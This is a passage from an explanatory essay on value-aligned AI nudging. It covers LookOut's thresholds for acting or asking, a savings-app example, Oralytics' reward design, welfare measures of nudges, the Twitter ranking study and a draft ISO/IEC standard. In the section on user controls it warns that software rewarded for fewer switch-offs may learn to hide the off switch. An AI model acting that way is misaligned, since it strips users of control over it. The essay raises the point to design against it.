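Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applies this reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft assistant that read a person's email and offered to open the calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the person wanted to arrange a meeting. It did nothing if the probability was below one threshold, acted if it was above a second, and asked if it was in between. The thresholds can change with the circumstances. For example, an unwanted interruption is more disruptive when someone is concentrating, so the threshold for acting should be higher. When LookOut couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week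 instead of guessing. The savings app could take a similarly cautious step by suggesting an extra £10 a month for a trial period.

LookOut's guesses were easier to check, though, because people who wanted the calendar usually opened it soon afterwards. A user may keep a higher contribution even if it doesn't suit her, so her keeping it doesn't show that the nudge was right.

The calculation can also mislead the app if its numbers are wrong. If the designers have forgotten about ready cash, they might put the loss from a misfit at 3 instead of 30. At a 70 percent chance of fit, nudging then appears to be worth 6.1 and asking 5, so the app sends the prompt and the user loses 2 points on average. Leaving out a value therefore removes the app's reason to ask about it. The probability can be wrong too, as when the shop's app became almost certain that Ted valued smoking. As a precaution, designers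 can question a small random sample of users even when the app is confident, and check whether the prompt fits about 95 percent of those for whom the app put the chance of fit at 95 percent, according to the users themselves.

### False answers and tired users

People often tap "yes" to get rid of a question. Suppose half the users who need the cash do this. The question then prevents only half the harm, and asking is worth

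$$10p - 15(1-p) - 2,$$

which is just 0.5 at a 70 percent chance of fit. Nudging now beats asking when the chance of misfit is below 2 in 15. The prompt is no safer than before, but the question has become less useful. Below a 68 percent chance of fit, the app should hold back.

Annoyance also shifts the choice from asking toward nudging. If repeated questions raise the burden of asking from 2 to 6, nudging is better than asking whenever the chance of misfit is below 1 in 5. Once the burden reaches 7.5, asking is never the best option. Taken literally, this means that an app that has worn its users out with questions should start nudging them without asking.

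That conclusion is suspect because it ignores that prompts are tiring too. If a prompt annoys the user as much as a question does, and she can raise her contribution on the same screen where she answers, asking is at least as good as nudging at every probability. The only disadvantage of asking is any extra annoyance a question causes.

One answer can also guide many decisions. If the app plans twelve monthly prompts with the same stakes and her answer stays valid for the year, the burden of asking works out to a sixth of a point per prompt. Nudging without asking then makes sense only when the chance of misfit is below 1 in 180. The app should therefore save its questions for matters that affect many later prompts, such as how much cash she wants in reserve.

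### Defaults, active choice and lighter designs

Designers can act on these results in several ways.

| Design | Example in the savings app | When it works best | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| General default | Everyone starts at 5 percent | It fits nearly everyone, and mistakes are cheap | The exceptions never change it |
| Personalised default | Users with recent overdrafts start at 1 percent | Records show whom each default fits | The records are intrusive or misleading |
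| Active choice | New users must enter a figure | People differ and know things the app doesn't | Tired or confused users enter anything |
| Reminder | "You planned to review your contribution in May" | The user has decided but forgets | The plan has changed, or the reminder comes late |
| Information that prompts reflection | Cash left each month, shown beside income at seventy | The user is undecided and has time to think | It upsets people or changes the wrong people's behaviour |
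| No intervention | The app stays silent | The stakes are low or the app's guess is poor | Some users miss help they would have welcomed |

A general default can harm people even when its average effect looks good. In *Brave new world?*, Sunstein (2025) considers the possibility that the people who benefit from automatic enrolment would have enrolled anyway, while some of the people it harms stay in through inertia. The scheme would then harm some people without helping anyone.

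Giving people information can also harm them. Sunstein cites evidence that calorie labels have less effect on people with self-control problems, for whom they are largely meant, than on other people. In a large sample, the average person would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. Some households would pay to stop receiving reports on their energy use, and it is probably best not to send them any.

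With active choice, the app asks users what they want instead of guessing, so it gets an answer that an untouched default wouldn't provide. But Sunstein (2017), in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*, objects that people often don't want to choose, so an institution that forces them to choose overrides their wishes. This is a good objection to compulsory choice. Designers can meet it by adding a "Choose for me" button and showing what it will do, so that users who press it have at least decided to delegate.

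Information can also slow a decision down. *Persuasion Meets AI* (Díaz Ferreyra, Aïmeur and colleagues, 2020) describes three nudges that researchers designed for Facebook users who were about to post. One delayed the post by 30 seconds, another showed who might see it, and the third described its emotional tone. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues favour warnings about risk because social networks display many signs of trustworthiness and few of danger. A savings app that shows a rising pension but never the chance of an overdraft has the same imbalance.

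### Personalised defaults and choice engines

Suppose a prompt to save more fits 95 percent of users overall. It fits 99 percent of salaried users, who make up 80 percent of the total, but only 79 percent of freelancers, who make up the rest. Nudging everyone is worth 8 points per user, while nudging the salaried users and asking the freelancers first is worth almost 8.9.

Sunstein argues for using such differences to set defaults. An employer could automatically enrol each worker in the pension plan most likely to improve that worker's well-being, based on everything relevant the employer knows. What suits people in their thirties differs from what suits people in their sixties. Sunstein admits that the right plan may be hard to identify for, say, a risk-averse man of fifty with two children and an income of $150,000, but argues that the employer can rule out many bad ones. This last claim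 is much easier to defend, because an employer doesn't need a detailed model of a worker's values to reject a plan that charges more for the same investments.

Sunstein's *choice engines* recommend one or more options after a person describes herself and what she wants, such as a laptop that costs under $1,200 and weighs less than three pounds. An engine that uses AI could take account of far more circumstances and help people who give too little weight to the future. In one of Sunstein's examples, a car that costs $800 more to buy saves $8,000 over ten years. The engine could point this out and still let the buyer choose the other car.

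To try out the idea of a choice engine, Sunstein told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs. It listed eight breeds, and he thought the answer was excellent. He knows a lot about dogs, but someone who knew less might not notice that the chatbot never asked how long the dog would be alone each day. The people who most need a choice engine are often the least able to notice when it leaves out a question like this.

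Privacy is one objection to personalising nudges. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues distinguish *explicit* user models, which people supply by answering questions, from *implicit* ones, which software builds from their clicks, likes and comments. Implicit models save people the trouble of answering, but people may never learn what the software has inferred. Personalisation also has to be worth the intrusion. In the example above, it gains about 0.9 points per user. If the app needs bank records to tell the two groups apart, a general design is better for any user to whom keeping those records private is worth more than that gain.

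Another objection is that choice engines can make errors. Sunstein warns that they may have biases of their own and that self-interested companies may use them to exploit people. The Regulatory Review's *Harnessing AI to Combat Climate Change* reports that he also warns that "coarse" engines could repeat the problems of measures that treat everyone alike. A coarse engine may even do more harm than an openly general default if users trust a figure labelled "chosen for you" without checking it.

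A choice engine can keep people from learning to choose for themselves even if it makes no mistakes. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to Sunstein, argues that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. On its account, the liberal case for free choice rests on the idea that people know best what is good for them, and AI undermines that idea by choosing better than they do. A user whose app sets her contribution well for twenty years may never learn to budget. If the app then starts to set it badly, she will have trouble noticing. The app also learns less about what she wants, because she has no occasion to tell it. Asking her to make an active choice every year or two would reduce both losses with little effort.

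### Letting values decide when advice appears

The timing of a recommendation affects how much thinking people do for themselves. In *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging*, Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues (2023) propose a framework that chooses the timing based on the values at stake. The machine can show its recommendation immediately, in which case the person tends to anchor on it and think fast. It can wait until she has made a first decision, so she has to compare the two. Or it can wait and then ask whether she wants to see the recommendation, which makes her consider how confident she is. The machine can also decide alone or leave the decision entirely to her.

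In their main example, Ganapini and colleagues want to support decision quality, human learning and human agency, meaning people's control over their own decisions. They choose among the five arrangements according to the machine's confidence and who has done better on similar problems:

| Machine's confidence | Machine has the better record | Person has the better record |
|---|---|---|
| Low | She decides, then sees the recommendation and may revise | She decides alone |
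| Medium | She sees the recommendation first | She decides, then chooses whether to see it |
| High | The machine decides | She decides, then sees the recommendation and may revise |

The table would be different with other values. If speed mattered more, the machine might show its recommendation first in more of these cases. Ganapini and colleagues are inconsistent about the case where the machine is highly confident and has the better record. In their table the machine decides, but in part of their text it shows its recommendation and leaves the decision to the person. Only the second suits a nudging system, because if the machine decides by itself, the person has no choice for it to influence.

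The framework suits problems with a right answer, such as which of two accounts charges lower fees. It is harder to apply to the balance between cash and pension, because nobody can record who judged that balance better without first settling what the user values. On such questions, the savings app should ask her for a figure before showing its own. Ganapini and colleagues haven't tested the framework and list open questions such as whether people anchor on AI advice and whether they learn more with it than by deciding alone.

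The calculation for the savings app can also include learning and agency. If deciding for herself is worth 1 point to the user, the net burden of a question falls from 2 points to 1, and nudging is better than asking only when the chance of misfit is below 1 in 30.

### Charging for each message

Oralytics is a health app that learns when to encourage people to brush their teeth. An electric toothbrush records each session, and twice a day an algorithm decides whether to send a message. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, designed its reward so that too many messages count against it:

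$$R = Q - C, \qquad Q = \min(B - P,\ 180).$$

Here $B$ is the number of seconds spent brushing and $P$ the number spent pressing too hard. The cap of 180 keeps the algorithm from encouraging people to brush for too long. The charge $C$ is zero if the algorithm sends no message. If it sends one, then

$$C = \xi_1\,[\bar B > 111]\,[\bar A > 0.5] + \xi_2\,[\bar A > 0.8],$$

where each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. $\bar B$ is the person's average brushing quality over the past week, and $\bar A$ is roughly the share of recent occasions on which she got a message. Before the trial, the team planned to set both $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ at 100.

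With those values, sending another message to someone who brushes well and has had messages 60 percent of the time deducts 100 points, so the message must add 100 seconds of good brushing to offset the deduction. If they would have scored 120 anyway, it can add at most 60, because the score stops at 180. Messaging someone who brushes badly deducts nothing until they have had messages more than 80 percent of the time.

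The formula doesn't include how evenly people brush the different parts of the mouth. The team considered adding this, but the data were available for only about 82 percent of sessions in the pilot study. The formula also doesn't include whether people mind the messages. Its penalty for sending messages depends on how many a person has received and how well they brush, and the team chose the size of the penalty by simulating which values would lead to the best brushing overall. Annoyance matters in this design because annoyed people stop responding. If someone hates the messages but still brushes well, their dislike doesn't affect the reward.

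In those simulations, having no charge always gave the worst results. But the simulated people became less responsive under exactly the conditions that triggered the charge, so this result was largely built into the simulations.

The deployed version also combined brushing quality with a proxy for burden, according to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024). *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on its use by 79 patients of Los Angeles dental clinics for 70 days each. The algorithm used one model for all patients because 140 decisions per person provided little data to learn from. In simulations based on the trial, average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with the shared model and 69.4 seconds with separate models.

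The algorithm learned that messages helped in the evening when someone had been brushing poorly, had received few messages and hadn't opened the app the day before. It also learned that messages didn't help in the morning when someone was brushing almost ideally, had received more messages and had opened the app. A third apparent pattern was probably due to chance. So the system found some situations in which it should hold back, at least where brushing was concerned.

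The system was less successful at timing. It scheduled messages throughout by the usual brushing times participants had given at the start. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined the 1,808 mornings and evenings on which a participant both received a message and brushed. In 47.6 percent of them, the participant brushed before the message arrived. Some people's routines had drifted, and others had never brushed at the times they gave. Even within ten weeks, then, the times people honestly report can be a poor guide to when to message them.

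A new trial predicts each person's brushing time from past sessions and schedules messages earlier when the prediction is less certain. Among the first 20 people to finish, 59 percent of brushing sessions came within three hours after the scheduled time, compared with 49 percent for the times they had stated. The trial sends each message with a probability of 50 percent. The new method improves the response model but doesn't address whether a person wants the messages.

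### Controls for the user

Whatever rule a system follows, it will sometimes misjudge what a person values, so she needs a way to correct it. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues want user models to be *scrutable*, or open to inspection, so that people can see how a system uses their data and catch inaccurate or unfair treatment. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* describes how Oralytics participants could see how long and how evenly they had brushed their teeth. The savings app should show the user its conclusions as well as her data, with a message such as "We think you would rather save more than keep extra cash, because you have kept the same contribution for three years." The user can then reply that she had never looked at the settings. Her correction must change the app's model of her values, not just its choice of nudge.

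A wrong nudge does less harm if it is easy to reverse. If the user can get her money back within a month, the loss from a misfit might fall from 30 points to 6, and nudging would beat asking whenever the chance of misfit is below 1 in 3. But this holds only if she notices in time. If half the users who need the cash don't notice, the average loss is 18 points and the threshold drops to 1 in 9. The people who overlook the refund are probably those who never change a default, so the app should tell them about the higher payment before the month ends.

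People also need an off switch, and preferably a setting between on and off. Horvitz let users put LookOut in a manual mode, in which it acted only when they clicked on it. They could also have it show a small symbol whenever it would otherwise have stepped in, and hover over the symbol to see what it would have done. Users could set the thresholds for asking and acting, too. The savings app could offer "advise me only when I ask", and keep to that choice instead of asking again the following week. Its designers should exclude the number of people who switch it off from its objective, or the software may learn to make the switch hard to find.

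## Testing whether a nudge serves people's values

The savings app now has a default, a rule for when to ask and an off switch. To find out whether these work, its designers would normally run an *A/B test*, which shows a new prompt to a random half of users, keeps the old one for the rest and compares how the two groups behave. If contributions are higher with the new prompt, the designers judge it better. This test reliably shows whether a prompt changes behaviour, but it can't detect a mistake about what users value.

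### Why uptake cannot reveal a value error

An A/B test on contributions can reveal errors in the app's response model but not in its value model. As before, saving more gains a user 10 points if it fits her and loses her 30 if it doesn't. Prompt A gets 200 out of 1,000 users to save more, and this fits 180 of them. Prompt B gets 300 out of 1,000 to save more, and this fits 210 of them. Prompt A produces a net gain of 1,200 points and prompt B a net loss of 600, but B wins the test because it gets more users to save more.

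Careful research often has the same gap. *Workers Auto-enrolled in Pensions Save, but also Borrow, More*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, explains that most studies of automatic enrolment looked only at retirement accounts, because the plan providers who shared their data had no other records. *Behavioral nudges prevent loan delinquencies at scale* reports a field experiment with 13 million student-loan borrowers, in which redesigned emails cut delinquencies by 0.42 percentage points. Falling behind on a loan can damage a borrower's credit rating and lead to docked wages, so delinquency is a far more meaningful measure than clicks on an email, but it doesn't show what borrowers went without to pay.

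### Measuring what the objective leaves out

The obvious thing to check about a pension default is whether it increases people's debt. *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* (Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues, 2024) used Britain's staggered introduction of automatic enrolment to study this. So many small firms had to join that the regulator spread their start dates between June 2015 and April 2017, using the last two digits of each firm's payroll tax number. Those digits are as good as random, so some employees had been in a pension longer than others by chance. The study linked the pension records of 649,747 employees at firms with 2 to 29 staff to their credit files from three successive Novembers.

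Each month of enrolment added £33 to £39 to the average employee's pension and £7 to their unsecured debt, such as personal loans and overdrafts, according to the latest figures from Beshears and colleagues. The new debt offset about a fifth of the pension savings and equalled roughly half of what employees paid in from their own wages. The number of people with unsecured debts didn't change, so the increase came from people who already borrowed.

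Other results were more encouraging. Employees became slightly more likely to have a mortgage, which adds debt but also buys a home. Over 41 months, the share who had defaulted on a debt in the previous six years fell by 1.6 percentage points, from about 16 percent. Beshears and colleagues suggest that defaults may have fallen because people in financial difficulty could stop their pension contributions instead of missing a loan payment.

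Loans and overdrafts rose more among younger and lower-paid employees, while pension savings rose more among older and better-paid ones. The extra borrowing was concentrated among people with good credit scores, presumably because the others couldn't get loans. A team that measures only debt may therefore overlook the users under the most strain, who have to cut their spending instead of borrowing.

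*Borrowing to Save?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2019) found no such rise in debt among civilian employees of the US Army. In August 2010, the Army began enrolling new staff automatically, with contributions set at 3 percent of pay. The researchers compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after, about four years into their jobs. Automatic enrolment had raised total contributions, including the employer's, by 4.1 percent of a year's salary. Debt other than car loans and first mortgages was 0.6 percent of salary lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and credit scores had hardly changed.

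These results conflict less than they seem to, because the Army data can't rule out the British result. The 95 percent confidence interval for the Army's debt figure, meaning the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −2.4 to +1.2 percent of salary. At the upper end, new debt would offset 29 percent of the new savings (1.2/4.1), more than the British study found. The estimate for first mortgages was even less precise, with an interval from −5.1 to +9.5 percent. The car-loan estimate also depended on the method. A 2017 draft by Beshears and colleagues reported a significant increase, but the main analysis in 2019 didn't. The British study deserves more weight on the question of debt because it had a much larger sample and random start dates.

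Even so, more debt doesn't prove that the default was a mistake. Employees may have borrowed because they didn't notice that their take-home pay had fallen, because they were moving house, or because they decided to spend some of the wealth they gained from their employers' contributions. Neither study measured people's spending or their savings outside the pension, so neither can distinguish between these explanations.

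The employer's contribution also limits what the designers of the savings app can learn from Britain. With that contribution and tax relief, £1 from an employee's wages put about £2.50 into the pension. If an employee borrowed the £1 on an overdraft at 19.7 percent, the average rate in 2018, and never repaid it, the money in the pension would exceed the debt for about seven years. This assumes the pension earned 5.7 percent a year, the recent return on one of the scheme's main funds. The app's users have no employer adding money, so, tax relief aside, a user who borrows to keep up her contributions loses money from the start. The same amount of new debt would therefore be a worse sign among the app's users.

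Designers can decide what else to measure by asking where the money or time for the new behaviour comes from. Beshears and colleagues cite a study in which reminders to pay credit card bills reduced late fees but increased overdraft fees. In another study, a change to a payment screen led cardholders to set up larger automatic payments, but they made smaller payments by hand and their debts stayed the same. Some effects appear only years later. Employees whose firm had automatically enrolled them in a pension saved less in their next employer's pension if they had to sign up for it themselves.

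### Asking what a nudge is worth to the people who receive it

A nudge can also cause harms that financial records don't show, such as cold rooms, lost time and guilt. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, measured these harms together by finding out how much people would pay to keep receiving the nudge. They studied Home Energy Reports, letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save. The company behind the reports was regularly sending them to about 15 million households.

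In the model that Allcott and Kessler use, a report changes a household's welfare by

$$\Delta V = -p\,\Delta e + \Delta f + \Delta M,$$

where $p$ is the price of energy, $\Delta e$ the change in the amount used, $\Delta f$ the change in what the household gets from using it, such as warmth, and $\Delta M$ the change in feelings such as pride or guilt. Suppose two households each save $10. One hadn't realised that its heating ran all night, and it loses only $1 worth of comfort by turning the heating off, so it gains $9. The other knew what its heating cost and considered the warmth worth $12, but turned it down because the letter was embarrassing. If the embarrassment itself costs another $1, that household loses $3. Their gas meters show the same saving.

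The experiment involved 19,929 gas customers in New York State. About half received up to four reports over the winter of 2014–15, and the last report came with a survey. It offered choices such as one between a $10 cheque and a $9 cheque plus four more reports the following winter. Anyone who picked the second option valued the reports at $1 or more. Other choices let people show that they would give up money to avoid the reports. The company then sent each household a cheque, more reports or both, depending on its answers.

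J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, a summary by a network that supports randomised trials, gives $2.80 as the average amount households would pay for a second winter of reports. One in five would pay at least $9, but 34 percent preferred not to receive the reports even for free. Saving energy cost the average household about $2.10 in money, time, discomfort and unpleasant feelings. After counting these costs, the programme's cost and the benefits of using less gas, the researchers estimated a gain to society of $0.77 per household. Leaving out the $2.10 would have made the gain look almost four times as large.

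The reports still passed the test, and Allcott and Kessler estimate that sending them only to the households most likely to benefit would double the gain. An A/B test on gas use would not identify those households, because a household that saves a lot of gas may hate the letters.

One objection to this method is that willingness to pay depends on income. If a nudge changes a person's welfare by $u$ and an extra dollar changes it by $\lambda$, they will pay about $u/\lambda$ for the nudge. Suppose a rich user gains 2 units of welfare and values a dollar at 0.5 units, while a poor user loses 3 units and values a dollar at 1.5 units. The rich user would pay $4 for the nudge and the poor user would pay $2 to avoid it. The nudge's total measured value is +$2, although the two users together lose 1 unit of welfare. Allcott and Kessler count a dollar the same for everyone, and the customers in their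 study earned about $94,400 on average.

Designers can deal with part of this problem by reporting results separately for each income group. They can also count how many people would refuse the nudge if it were free. Income affects the size of $u/\lambda$ but not its sign, so a poor user's refusal counts as much as a rich user's. This count ignores how much each person gains or loses, so it should supplement the average.

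Willingness to pay also depends on how the survey frames the question. Some versions of the energy survey reminded people that the reports compared them with their neighbours, and those households would pay $0.69 less than households that got no reminder. That difference is nearly as large as the estimated gain of $0.77. The reminder may have brought real discomfort to mind, since heavy energy users were more likely to say that the reports made them feel pressured or guilty. But people might equally have forgotten the discomfort within a day of opening each letter, in which case the reminder exaggerated it. The safest course is to report the results under each wording, and to treat the nudge as beneficial only if it passes under every one.

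The method also requires people to know what they are paying for. Allcott and Kessler surveyed households that had already received reports for a winter, so they could judge from some experience. A user of the savings app can judge whether she likes its monthly prompts, but she won't know for decades whether her contribution was right. The designers can therefore use willingness to pay to test the prompts, but not to choose the default.

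### Finding out who gains and who loses

A nudge can correct people's mistakes on average and still make them worse off, as Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2025) show in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* The reason is that large mistakes do disproportionate harm. If a shopper overvalues a sugary drink by 10 cents, she buys it only on occasions when it was almost worth the price anyway. If she overvalues it by 20 cents, she makes about twice as many bad purchases and loses about twice as much on each, so the total loss is four times as large. The average loss therefore depends on the average of the squared mistakes,

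$$\mathbb{E}[b^2] = (\mathbb{E}[b])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b),$$

where $b$ is the amount by which a person overvalues the drink. A label that brings the average mistake down to zero can still increase the loss if it makes people's mistakes more varied.

Suppose half of all shoppers overvalue a drink by $2 and the other half judge it correctly. Three labels each lower what shoppers would pay by an average of $1, but they influence different people:

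| Label | Mistake of those who overvalued the drink | Mistake of those who judged correctly | Average mistake | Average squared mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 | $0 | $1 | 2 |
| Influences only those who overvalued it | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| Influences everyone equally | $1 | −$1 | $0 | 1 |
| Influences only those who judged correctly | $2 | −$2 | $0 | 4 |

All three labels would reduce sales by about the same amount and correct the average mistake. But one of them doubles the loss, because it deters people who were right to enjoy an occasional drink and does nothing for those who drink too much.

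Allcott and colleagues tested real labels for sugary drinks and for cars' fuel economy. The labels reduced purchases of sugary drinks and of cars with low fuel economy, but may have lowered welfare because they changed how much mistakes vary between people. In some markets, a label affects welfare only through this variation. For example, if a tax already offsets the average mistake, shifting that average with a label adds no benefit. The same is true if supply is fixed and sellers cut the price until they sell as much as before, because the label then changes only who buys.

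The test's main weakness is that researchers have to estimate each person's mistake, which means deciding what that person would choose without it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that purchases alone can't determine this, so the answer depends partly on the researchers' model. Allcott and colleagues registered their study in advance but didn't submit a detailed analysis plan, because the model would have been hard to specify beforehand. A team that uses the method should therefore check whether its conclusion holds under other reasonable estimates of people's mistakes.

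The savings app could easily have the same fault as the worst label. Conscientious users read every prompt and may already save enough, while users who neglect their pensions ignore the app. The designers can check for this by recording each user's cash and pension savings before sending a prompt, then seeing whose contributions rise. If most of the increase comes from people with adequate pensions and little cash, the prompt is reaching the wrong users, even if the average user saves too little.

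### Comparing what an algorithm picks with what people say they want

A social media feed produces no clear sign of harm like an overdraft, so its users' own judgement is often the best available evidence. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) used that judgement to test the ranking algorithm of Twitter, now called X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The algorithm favoured tweets that it predicted a user would reply to, share or linger on. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan before they began.

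In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them. Comparing the two sets removes the effect of whom people follow, so a difference should reflect the algorithm.

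The results, in standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary), were as follows:

| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

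Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the algorithm than without it, so it passed the usual test. But users said they only slightly preferred its choices overall to a plain list of recent tweets, and for political tweets they preferred the plain list. An average over all topics would have hidden the result for political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then tried ranking by what people said they wanted. For each user, they took the ten highest-rated tweets from the twenty or so in the study. This feed contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's, but almost all the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Ranking by stated preference might therefore show people more of what they already believe.

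Users might not want that result either. Someone can dislike each tweet from her political opponents and still want to know what they think, but she can't express a wish for balance by rating tweets one at a time. The researchers also tested a version that broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without hostility. It greatly reduced hostility towards the other side and avoided the increase in like-minded content. Both versions had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which the algorithm had selected, so it is unclear how either would perform on a full platform.

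In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants spent a minute with a mock feed of eight posts, reacting as they normally would. They then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to high-quality news sources than to low-quality ones, but had engaged with both about equally often in the mock feed.

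In interviews, each participant chose one of three imaginary young people (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" and a conservative) and built a feed for that person from 15 posts. Participants mostly put trustworthy sources near the top. Their feeds were less similar to a popularity ranking than randomly arranged feeds were. They also contained about as much political variety as the popularity ranking, whereas the Twitter users had favoured their own side in their ratings.

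The later study doesn't overturn the earlier one. People may be more open-minded on behalf of an imaginary person than for themselves, and the 15 posts were already politically mixed. Kim and colleagues also excluded four people whose behaviour matched what they said they wanted, so the study can't show how common the mismatch is. But the study supports asking about whole feeds as well as single posts. A platform could test this on a larger scale by having the same users rate individual posts and then choose between two complete versions of their own feed.

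Four of the 20 participants built feeds much like the popularity ranking. Two did so on purpose, one because he was thinking like a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted trustworthy news but couldn't tell which sources were reliable, so a ranking that followed their choices would give them the opposite of what they asked for.

People answering surveys may also claim to want serious news because it sounds better, or answer carelessly after the fifteenth tweet. The order and wording of questions can change the answers as well. Researchers can reduce these problems but not eliminate them. Milli and colleagues shuffled the tweets and excluded people who failed attention checks. They also had a language model judge the tweets' content, and its judgements led to similar results. The coins in the later study forced participants to choose, so they couldn't approve of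 everything worthy. Giving answers consequences, as the energy survey did, also helps. For example, a platform could tell users that they will get the feed they pick for the next month.

A feed's layout and ranking influence behaviour at least as strongly as a questionnaire's design influences answers. The company that benefits from the behaviour also controls the layout and ranking. Critics of surveys therefore can't assume, as they sometimes do, that behaviour is the more accurate measure of people's values. When surveys and behaviour disagree, either could be wrong, and the team should find out why they disagree before it optimises for either.

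### A monitoring plan for the savings app

The designers of the savings app can combine these tests. Before they introduce a new default or prompt, they should set aside a random group of users who won't get it, and write down what they will measure and when they will stop:

| What to watch | Measure | Compare with | Pause the nudge if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes outside the objective | Overdrafts and new borrowing within three months | Users without the nudge | The data can't rule out a rise of 2 percentage points |
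| Subgroups | The same outcomes among freelancers, low earners and users with no savings | Similar users without the nudge | The same limit applies in any of these groups |
| Reversals | Users who lower their contribution after seeing the full figures | Users who lower it unprompted | More than one in ten of those who see the figures lower it |
| Regret | "Would you choose this amount again?" after three months and a year | Users with a different default | Regret is clearly more common than under the other default |
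| Repeat surveys | Choices between plans, with reasons, at sign-up and every year | Users who get no prompts | Answers drift apart and users' reasons don't explain it |

The comparison group makes this plan safer than the earlier rule of lowering the default once more than one user in twenty went overdrawn. Without one, the team could blame the default for overdrafts caused by Christmas spending, or attribute overdrafts it did cause to a weak economy.

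On a shared platform, a nudge can affect the comparison group too. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, studied news rankings that respond to users' clicks and highlights. People with extreme views highlight more articles, which moves those articles up the list for more moderate readers. If a platform changes how much highlights count for half its users but everyone's activity feeds the same ranking, both halves will see the effects and the comparison will understate them, so each group needs its own ranking.

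The team also needs enough users to detect harm. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of $\delta$ in an outcome that affects a share $p$ of users, each group needs roughly

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

people. If about 11 percent of users go overdrawn in three months and the team wants to detect a rise of 2 percentage points, it needs about 3,900 users in each group. If only a fifth of users are freelancers, it needs nearly 20,000 in each group to detect the same rise among them. A small company can't always manage this. It could run the test for longer or recruit extra freelancers, but it shouldn't report that freelancers are safe because it found no significant harm.

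For the same reason, the limit on overdrafts applies to the largest increase the data can't rule out. With 3,900 users per group, the margin of error is about 1.4 points. Suppose overdrafts are 1 point higher among users with the new default. That difference isn't statistically significant, so many teams would carry on. Under the plan, they would pause the default or keep it to a small group until they had more data, because the true increase could be as high as 2.4 points. This puts the burden of proof on the team, which is reasonable when the app made the change and users would bear the cost.

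Some alarms will be false. If a team checks five outcomes in each of four groups, and each of the 20 checks is independent and has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Milli and colleagues had 26 outcomes and corrected for this statistically. The app's team could choose two or three comparisons in advance as the only ones that trigger an automatic stop, and investigate alarms from the others by repeating the test on new users.

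A low reversal rate may not mean that users approve of their contribution, because those who never open the settings never reverse anything. The team should show a random sample of users how much cash they have left each month and what they can expect at seventy, then ask them to confirm or change their contribution. If 2 percent of users lower it unprompted but 25 percent of the sample do, most of the users who wanted a lower contribution had kept the higher one through inertia. The team should also follow people who opt out or delete the app. In the British pension study, 14 percent of employees opted out within the first month, and the researchers had no credit records for them. The opt-out rate was 7.6 percent among people under 30 and 31.4 percent among those aged 60 or over, so the employees missing from the data were disproportionately older.

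The power to stop a nudge should belong to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on contributions. Switching off the prompts isn't enough, because most users who raised their contributions will leave them at the higher amount. The app should tell each of these users what the team found, show the amount they paid before and let them return to it with one tap. Before launch, the team should decide whether the app will automatically restore the old amount for users who don't respond and keep going overdrawn.

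## What technical standards and design guidance ask for

The savings app's designers have so far written their own tests and limits. A technical standard would let outsiders check the app against requirements that its makers didn't write and that other companies share. Two committees are developing standards for nudging, but neither has finished. Until then, designers can use a general standard for building values into products and several shorter guides.

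### A draft standard for AI-enhanced nudges

ISO and the IEC are jointly developing a draft international standard, ISO/IEC DIS 25029, on *AI-enhanced nudges*, meaning digital nudges that an AI system selects, personalises or generates. According to ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging*, it will contain definitions, guidelines, requirements and use cases. *Artificial intelligence. AI-enhanced nudging*, from the British standards body BSI, adds that the document should support people who protect consumers and workers as well as organisations that nudge.

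An earlier European project had the same name. Its proposers argued in BSI's *AI-enhanced Nudging* that nudges are so subtle and widespread that authorities find it hard to enforce existing laws against them. They planned methods for outside audits as well as self-assessment, and wanted to settle how much remaining risk was acceptable before release. Genorma's catalogue entry *AI-enhanced nudging* records the project's deletion in October 2022. ISO and the IEC registered their project in April 2024, according to Genorma's *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging*. The published scope of the ISO/IEC project doesn't mention outside audits.

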